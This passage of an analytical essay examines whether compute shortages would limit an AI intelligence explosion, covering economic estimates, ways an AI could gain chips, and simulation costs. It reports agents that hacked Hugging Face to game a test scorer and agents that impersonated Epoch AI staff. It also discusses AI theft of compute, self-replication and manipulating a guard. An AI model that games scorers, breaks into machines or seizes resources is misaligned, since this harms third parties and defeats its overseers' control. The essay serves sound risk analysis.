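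This gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so thinking can replace compute quite easily and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second model, because researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about AI models as those models grow. It replaces research compute with the number of "near-frontier" experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This model gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can make up for a missing experiment.

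The data fit both models because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as firms do when one input can replace another. But the largest AI models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of compute halves while the largest model takes ten times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs five times as much. If we look at the price of experiments instead, the companies spent a growing share of their money on them even as they became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that the companies couldn't manage without them.

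The near-zero result partly follows from how Whitfill and Wu built their data. They set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. If experiments were irreplaceable and their number never changed, new researchers would have added nothing, yet OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled their staff every year from 2022 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed much over time.

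The ratio also looks wrong. Josh You later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and training compute went to experiments, and Denain and Wu found similar proportions at Chinese developers. The error doesn't matter if the ratio was off by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The 2.58 estimate is also sensitive to the data and method. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, and with equal weights it would imply a ceiling at around 300 times today's pace. They also point out that if the baseline model were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

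Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieves. This would be expensive. A cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

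### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives seven reasons to think that compute is less of a bottleneck in AI research than economists' estimates suggest.

Two of these arguments concern the quality of the estimates. Economists find ρ difficult to measure in any industry. They also measure it where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands while compute stayed fixed. Both are equally good reasons to distrust a ceiling of 5.7 and a ceiling of 100, so they widen the uncertainty without making an explosion more likely.

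Davidson also points out that studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to 0. Charles Jones suggested that this is because firms eventually invent methods of production suited to whatever they have plenty of. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks instead of decades. But they would have to find out which new methods worked, and this could also take experiments. The stock of capital was also growing over those longer periods, while the question here is what happens if it doesn't grow.

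Davidson notes that, in the extreme case, enough AI researchers could replace an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't offer this as a practical plan, and it wouldn't avoid the need for computing power, since the AI researchers run on the same chips.

A stronger reply is that economists measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, differences in talent between existing people are already enough to exceed a ceiling of 5.7. The CES formula treats a smarter workforce only as a larger L, and no increase in L can raise progress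 above the ceiling. Smarter researchers can exceed it only by learning more from each experiment, which good researchers obviously do but the formula doesn't include.

Some recent evidence suggests that the quality of ideas matters more than the quantity of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' budget covered experiments as well as thinking, so more compute would probably not have helped them much without better ideas.

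Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. With ρ at −0.4, a company that suddenly gained trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't progress even six times as fast as it does now. He considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, and any ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible. Such researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop the hopeless ones early and optimize every layer of the software. Most of this has no good equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The examples are reasonable, but they don't establish a particular ceiling. Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low one.

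He also argues that the CES formula describes a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, whereas AI research may need just one route that works. Some routes don't need large experiments. An engineer can check a faster version of a routine calculation just by timing it. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. AI would have to find a great many improvements of that size, or much bigger ones, before this route could replace experiments.

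Better training data is another possible route, but it also has bottlenecks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that companies already spend around 20% of their compute on generating data, so this route doesn't avoid the compute shortage. It also quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, as saying that the work depends heavily on a small number of human experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI researchers could invent a learning algorithm that needs far less data, and concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it. But finding that algorithm would probably require experiments, which use compute.

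### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson's most important reply is that the sceptic holds compute fixed, but research depends on how many experiments that compute can run. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers.

The ceiling disappears if each doubling of software efficiency doubles both thinking and experiments. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output, whatever the value of ρ. Research effort therefore doubles too, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

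The sceptic can answer that experiments on models of a given ability soon become useless. Researchers learn little about next year's model from experiments on one as weak as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, however little computing power those experiments come to need. If useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, a company with fixed hardware can run only a fixed number of them. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't help here, because they improve the experiment and the full training run by the same factor.

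Davidson has two answers to this. One is that the same argument would have wrongly predicted a slowdown in algorithmic progress over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress did not slow down. But a company runs experiments on its own chips, and the leading companies have been adding compute faster than everyone else. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Training compute for notable models has grown at a similar rate, four- to fivefold a year, so the number of near-frontier experiments that Anthropic can run may have hardly changed.

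His other answer is that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they can test an idea on small models and extrapolate, as AI companies already do routinely. If they can extrapolate from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But that alone only raises the limit that computing power puts on research. To keep from reaching the new limit, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating, so that a thousandth of the size is enough now, a millionth later, and so on.

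Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value within that range matters little early in an explosion and a great deal later. The table above supports this for a tenfold increase in thinking, where the speed is 2.8 if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 if ρ is 0. At a thousandfold increase, the speeds already differ widely, at 10 and 32.

He then gives a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks, and calls the figure very tentative. It refers to a specific event, a rise of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute, in less than a year, with no new hardware. With hardware fixed, software would have to become 100,000 times as efficient. At the usual estimate of a tripling every year this would take ten and a half years, so the pace over that one year would have to average more than ten times today's. A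 ceiling of 5.7 rules this out. A ceiling of 32 allows it, provided that thinking multiplies by about a thousand early on and ideas don't get much harder to find. (If software efficiency already grows tenfold a year, as one newer estimate has it, the required speed-up is only fivefold, and even the lower ceiling would just about do.)

Davidson's definition is demanding. If software became 10,000 times as efficient over eighteen months, it wouldn't count, though few people would find that reassuring.

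### Algorithms that need a big computer

Extrapolation from small experiments works only if an algorithm that helps a small model also helps a large one, but some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a language model needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mostly on small models, for which memory wasn't a serious problem, so its value wasn't obvious. It became very important as models grew. The example is imperfect because the method's main benefit is to make models cheaper to run, which a test that measured only how well small models predict text would have missed anyway.

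Better evidence comes from work by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length. It found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest ones. Suppose that A stands for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute. Researchers usually assume that capability is A × T, so better algorithms always help. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

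capability = min(A, T) × T

If T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the computer isn't big enough for the better algorithms. An AI that improved only its software would stop at a capability of 10,000.

The same effect would make past software progress look greater than it was. Another Epoch AI article suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few algorithms that became more valuable as companies added compute. If so, part of what researchers have counted as software progress depended on new hardware, and estimates of r based on those figures would be too high for a world with fixed hardware.

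Cunningham and colleagues also describe how self-improvement could continue despite a shortage of compute. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their employers kept buying larger computers. If compute had been scarce, they would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. No one knows how many such methods exist, but there may be plenty left to find, because the largest companies have had little need for them.

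### Compute's share of Anthropic's speed-up

Real companies don't keep their compute fixed, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress depends on compute. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half.

He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt's article on Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain:

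pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the CES formula at ρ = 0, with slightly more weight on labour than on compute. If AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive and compute doesn't change, software progress only doubles.

But a company wouldn't leave its compute unchanged. If its researchers can suddenly prepare three times as many experiments, the chips that run them become more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, the equation attributes 55% of the resulting speedup to labour and 45% to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes. If progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI without the extra compute would have made it about 1.4 times as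 fast, instead of the 1.7 that METR's figure implies.

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. For AI's share to fall below half, research compute must have grown by at least about 1.7 times for each doubling of researchers' productivity due to AI. That is plausible for a company whose spending on compute quadruples every year, but some of that spending goes to chips that serve customers and aren't available for experiments. METR's finding doesn't settle whether research compute grew that fast, because it ruled out faster growth only in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments.

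With hardware fixed, the part of the speed-up that came from extra compute would not have happened. This holds even though it is fair to credit AI for the extra compute, since Anthropic had more use for compute once AI had made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict research compute, because these would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

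Lorica reports that METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. This doesn't contradict Tadepalli, because a company that can keep buying chips won't run into a shortage of them. It is also weak evidence about an AI that can't get more chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* may lead to better figures, since it proposes that the company report how it allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI.

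### How far software alone could go

Even without a shortage of compute, software can't improve forever. Every task takes some minimum amount of computation, and the closer a program comes to that minimum, the less there is to gain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress AI could make before software reaches its limits. They ran many simulations with different assumptions about r, about the speed-up when AI takes over AI research, and about how far software is from those limits. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

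These are years of combined hardware and software progress at recent rates. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows 12 to 15 times a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of a few thousand in three years and more than ten billion in ten. The five orders of magnitude in Davidson's other estimate would take between four and five years. His 10–40% for that event therefore fits reasonably well between the 60% and the 20%.

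The distance to the limits is the most speculative part. Davidson interviewed people about how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and by how much, and asked others to review the answers. Nobody has built a system near these limits, so the true range may be much wider than the one in the simulations. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

Step 2 of the argument says that a shortage of computing power would not stop AI from improving itself once it has crossed the self-improvement threshold. The evidence doesn't establish this. The claim would be true if small experiments remained a good guide to ever more capable models, but false if useful experiments had to grow along with the largest models. The only attempt to measure this in AI companies produced results supporting each possibility. The best-supported view is probably Davidson's, that limited compute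 would do little to slow the early part of an intelligence explosion but might well end it after a few orders of magnitude.

An efficiency gain of a few orders of magnitude might be enough for the argument. If OpenAI's software became a thousand times as efficient, its roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents could do as much AI work as 1.7 billion running today's software, about a hundred times the number running worldwide at the end of 2025. But the gain would apply only to AI work. The chips would still perform about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations per second, so the company would have no more computing power than before for tasks whose computing requirements don't depend on the efficiency of AI software.

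## How an AI could get more computing power, and how fast

Better software multiplies the AI work that a set of chips can do. For any further gain, an AI would need more chips, and according to step 3 of the argument, it could get them quickly. Its developer could give it a larger share of the company's chips. It could also earn money to rent some, use other people's machines without permission, or have new ones built. This could take anywhere from hours to years, depending on the route.

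### More work from the same chips

Cunningham and colleagues found that better software cut the compute needed to train a language model as good as GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, so for this one purpose a developer with a fixed stock of chips could do twice as much every nine months.

GPT-2's performance is easy to match, and estimates for stronger models are higher and less consistent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. Another study it cites found that the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3 on another. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when companies compete on price. After allowing for both effects, *The Price of Progress* estimates a factor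 of about 3 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That is close to an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. However, the agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Epoch AI measured the compute needed to train models and *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running them.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and finds that this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that another model has already reached, which is easier than getting there first, partly because a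 new model can be trained on the output of a stronger one. But catch-up is what matters for an AI trying to run more copies of itself, since it only needs a model that is as good as it is now and needs less compute.

Somebody would still have to train the more efficient model, which can take weeks or months. Better code for running the existing model helps as soon as someone installs it, but the chip's maximum speed limits the gain. An AI could also use weaker agents as helpers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives Jason Li's estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. Switching from a few strong agents to many weak ones would help with work that divides into simple pieces, but would hardly help with a problem that only the strong agents can solve.

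Outsiders would find it hard to notice an AI becoming more efficient, because nobody has to order chips or apply for a building permit. The developer would probably notice and welcome the gain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of computing is plummeting but usage is rising even faster, so total spending keeps climbing. When better software frees up chips, companies fill them with customers' work. The AI that found the improvement gets those chips only if somebody decides to give them to it.

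### A larger share of the developer's chips

A developer can reassign chips that are already installed, powered and connected within hours, but only up to the size of its fleet. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about a million, and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. If the company wished, an AI running on 1% of one of these fleets could get a hundred times as much computing power, while one already using half could only double its share.

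Something like this is already happening. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. Chip production doesn't grow anywhere near that fast. This growth can't go on for long, because the share can't exceed 100%.

Handing over the whole fleet of chips would be expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The company, which was already making an operating loss, would forgo roughly that much revenue for each day it switched off its products to free the chips.

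Companies that own their chips have more room to expand, but less than their totals suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, about two and a half times what DeepMind used. But about half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, whose customers have contracts.

The fleets are also growing. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in two years, so if an AI had held a constant share of it, its compute would have roughly quadrupled each year without the AI doing anything to get more.

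The main obstacle is that people at the company can refuse to give the AI more computing power. They will agree if the AI seems trustworthy and the work seems worth the chips, and an unfriendly AI could meet both conditions. If it were useful, its developer would give it more computing power for ordinary business reasons, and it would not need a plan to seize any.

### Earning money and renting

Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more money, the money pays for more compute, and the compute produces more capable AI. They think this is plainly happening already inside individual companies. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Yudkowsky, describes a broader version, an AI's returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which are the gains from putting thinking into better thinking. Buying chips is an indirect way to do this, and it is easier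 to measure.

Anthropic is the best example. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next. By the third quarter, compute spending was nearly $10 billion.

A company can go faster still by borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic announced the programme when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of the debt for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying.

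The lenders will release the money in about sixteen stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive. Even a customer with tens of billions of dollars has to wait for delivery. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading companies.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows $895.4 billion in commitments to buy and lease, plus an estimated $150 to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total. The payments run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and that most of the longer-term commitments fall after 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$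 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) adds that $213.8 billion is conditional or open to termination. The most useful figure for judging speed is the $69.8 billion, which is about 1.7 times the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, though the company may well sign more contracts.

An AI without a famous company behind it would start much smaller. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its neighbour, Colossus 2. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At that price, $1 million would rent 20 of them for a year, and $1 billion would rent 20,000, about one in 800 of those running at the end of 2025.

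Cloud companies rent out small numbers of chips by the hour, so an AI with money and an account could start using them within minutes. To rent a large part of a data centre, it would need a contract, a person or company to sign it, and a seller with spare capacity. If the data centre is already running, a new customer can take over fairly quickly. If not, the customer has to wait for installation, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

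Renting moves chips from one user to another without adding to the total supply. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest AI developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the whole industry.

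### Is there any hardware overhang left?

The old argument assumed that plenty of suitable computers would already exist, so the AI wouldn't have to wait for deliveries. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. If one such system can run, many probably can. Bostrom gave this in *Superintelligence* as one reason progress might be sudden.

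Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, based a prediction about timing on the same idea. They started with a familiar forecast that computers as powerful as the brain would soon be cheap, and that AI of human ability would follow within a few decades. If the software proved harder to develop than the hardware, computers would keep getting cheaper while programmers struggled, and by the time the AI arrived, many machines could already run it.

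Suppose one copy of the AI needs a computer that costs a billion dollars today. If programmers finish the software now, a few rich organisations can run a few copies. If they finish in twenty years and the price of computing halves every two years, the same computer will cost about a million dollars, and a billion dollars will be enough to run a thousand copies. Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), therefore predicts that an early takeoff would be slower and more predictable than a late one.

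2026 looks more like the early case. Companies buy AI chips because they already have software that can use them, and they can't get enough. Between the start of the year and May, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30%. Bogaart and colleagues report that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion over the year and still fall short of demand.

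A shortage of memory also limits how many copies of an AI can run, even when spare processors are available, because an AI chip needs fast memory beside the processor to hold the model's billions of numbers. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026.

So there is no large stock of idle AI chips, but chips already in use also count as an overhang if someone could divert them. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to select advertisements and social media posts, generate images, or run weaker language models. An AI that could do far more valuable work would let its owner outbid those users. The owner would still have to pay for the chips and find sellers willing to give them up.

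The overhang could still be large. If a future AI could do most office jobs and needed no more computing power than today's frontier agents, there could be as many as 171 million copies by Li's upper estimate, which is about the size of the American workforce. A sudden improvement in software would make the overhang larger, because an algorithm that cut the computing power an AI needs by 90% would let the same chips run ten times as many copies. So whether Shulman and Sandberg's abrupt late case is still possible depends on how suddenly the software improves.

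### Using machines without permission

A few companies own most of the chips that an AI might try to steal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

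Because the chips are so concentrated, one successful break-in could open up a great many of them, but their owners employ large security teams. The chip shortage also makes large thefts harder to hide, because when nearly every chip has a paying user, an AI that seizes ten thousand of them will interrupt somebody's work. Home computers would be easier to take over but much less useful, because few have enough fast memory for a frontier model and the connections between them are slow.

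AI agents have already used other people's machines on a large scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at the company, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own commands on its servers. OpenAI says that in a later incident, on 19 July, five agents ran commands on its own research computers. The investigation did not cover this incident.

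The agents' main motive was not to gain compute. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and wanted a passing score anyway. They believed an automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

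By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, and activity dropped sharply. An AI that wanted compute for its own sake would first have tried to keep running somewhere its developer couldn't stop it. These agents had access to outside servers, but the attack still depended heavily on runs that OpenAI had started and that later ended.

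The incident is good evidence that current agents can break into a company's computers together and will sometimes do it without instructions, but weak evidence that they seek more computing power. That is only partly comforting, because an agent with almost any large goal could use more compute, and these agents attacked a company over a test score. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

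Smaller incidents have followed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three in October 2026, in which agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data.

To keep running on stolen or rented machines, an AI would also have to copy itself. It would need the file of numbers that makes up the model, a computer able to run it, a way to pay or to stay hidden, and a way to start again after someone shut it down. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a set of tests of these skills called RepliBench. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model then available succeeded at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and copy a model out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled with identity checks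 and with setting up copies that would last.

The institute concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of copying themselves in the wild, but that conclusion is now old. The July attack involved long, coordinated work against a real company, which is harder in some respects than the institute's tests. But the agents in that attack did not demonstrate that they could stay in for months while defenders searched for them, which is a different skill from breaking in.

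### New chips, power plants and factories

Building hardware is the slowest route, but it is the only one that adds to the world's total computing power. The existing industry is already expanding quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

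Growth of this kind comes from existing factories, because new ones take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. An AI could design a better chip much sooner, but it would still need a plant to make it.

Electricity and money are also limits. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the electricity demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January, about twice that of New York City. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip.

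China has money, engineers and a huge industrial base, but the United States restricts its access to the best chips. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. An AI trying to get its own supply of chips would have to deal with the same few suppliers, which governments know how to pressure.

Economic growth also limits how long the current pace can last. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the largest companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. If total investment grew at that rate, it would equal all of today's world output in under nine years. Long before then, AI would have to make the economy grow faster or the build-out would slow down.

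*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how much faster the economy could grow if AI could do all the work that people do. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the machines and buildings each industry holds. He calculates from these the fastest rate at which the whole system of industries could reproduce itself.

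Suppose a factory can make all the parts of a second factory in a year. Today the second factory would stand empty because nobody can manufacture its workers. That is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If robots can do the work, the factory can make them too, so there will be two factories after one year and four after two.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the methods of 2017 could double its physical output about once a year. With construction delays, output would still double in well under two years. If half the output went to people instead of new machines, the doubling time would be 20 months. The robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result.

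Growth would be slower at first, because almost none of the automated factories exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, which probably makes it too cautious. It also assumes an AI that can do everything a human worker can, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold without more workers, because those freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. That is true on average, but retraining could take a long time, for example if a lorry driver had to become a specialist in chip-making equipment.

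Chips are a harder case than the average product. The most advanced ones come mainly from Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. American tables from 2017 contain little about either. Binder gets similar results from the tables of other advanced economies, but no country has the whole supply chain. An automated economy could double its output of steel and concrete every year and still be short of chips.

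AI compute already grows faster than Binder's fully automated economy, roughly tripling each year rather than doubling, because AI is taking a growing share of an ordinary economy and chips are improving. An automated economy could keep growing after AI had taken all the share it could get. The 10²⁵ operations per second imagined in the 2010 LessWrong post is about five hundred times the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Reaching it would take a little under six years at the present tripling and nine years at one doubling a year.

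Building is also the most visible way to get compute, because factories and power stations need land and permits, and anyone can photograph them. Governments could forbid them, but Binder doubts that every government would, because a country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

Several routes can operate at once, and their effects multiply. Suppose an AI runs on a tenth of its developer's chips. If the developer gives it all of them, quadruples the fleet within a year, and improves the software 2.5-fold, the AI can do a hundred times as much AI work as before. For tasks that don't benefit from better AI software, it has forty times as much compute. Because the developer makes all these decisions, the AI would not have broken any rules or built any factories.

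| Time | Route | Possible gain | What limits or blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | The developer reassigns chips it already uses | Up to its whole fleet: 0.6 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | The developer's consent and lost revenue |
| Hours to days | Renting a few chips, or breaking into a few machines | Perhaps tens to thousands of chips | Money, identity checks, security teams |
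| Weeks | Renting a data centre that already runs | Hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, for billions of dollars a year | Few have space, and someone must sign |
| Months | Better AI software | About 2.5 to 10 times a year on most estimates, for AI work only | The pace of research |
| Months | New chips from existing factories | About 4 times a year for the fastest-growing developers | Memory, power and competing orders |
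| Years | New chip plants and power stations | Enough to keep the world's stock growing | Construction time, a few key suppliers, governments |
| Years | Fully automated industry | Output doubles every one to two years, after a slower start | AI that can do all human work, and permission to build |

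## How much computing power a simulation would need

Whether these routes would supply enough computing power depends on what the AI wants it for. Step 4 of the argument mentions a simulation of people and worlds, and people use the word "simulation" for at least five different tasks:

- predicting what a person will say
- running a working copy of one person's brain
- running millions of such copies
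- running a whole human history, with detail only where somebody looks
- calculating the physics of the entire Earth exactly.

Prediction takes by far the least computing power, because the AI doesn't have to copy whatever goes on in the person's head. For each token it reads or writes, a language model does roughly two operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 10¹⁵ FLOP for a 500-token reply, or one second of an H100's time at peak speed. An AI with a 100-megawatt data centre could try a million arguments on a model of Dave, the guard in Armstrong's story, in about six seconds, or ten minutes if the chips ran at a hundredth of their peak speed.

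One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that an AI able to run millions of perfect copies of Dave could find out by trial and error exactly what to say to him. But a rough model of how people like Dave respond could be enough, and its quality would depend more on what the AI had read about him than on how many chips it had.

### One brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) call a model a "simulation" if it reproduces only some of a system's properties and an "emulation" if it reproduces all the relevant ones. Emulating a brain would mean scanning it in great detail and running a software model of its parts that is faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. A "person emulation" does this for one particular mind, and Armstrong's AI is threatening to make several million of them.

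To estimate the cost, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. A coarse model with 10¹³ connections, one operation each and a hundred updates a second comes to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. More detailed models cost far more:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
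| Pulses of individual neurons (a "spiking" network) | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each small piece of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of a hundred chemicals in each piece | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

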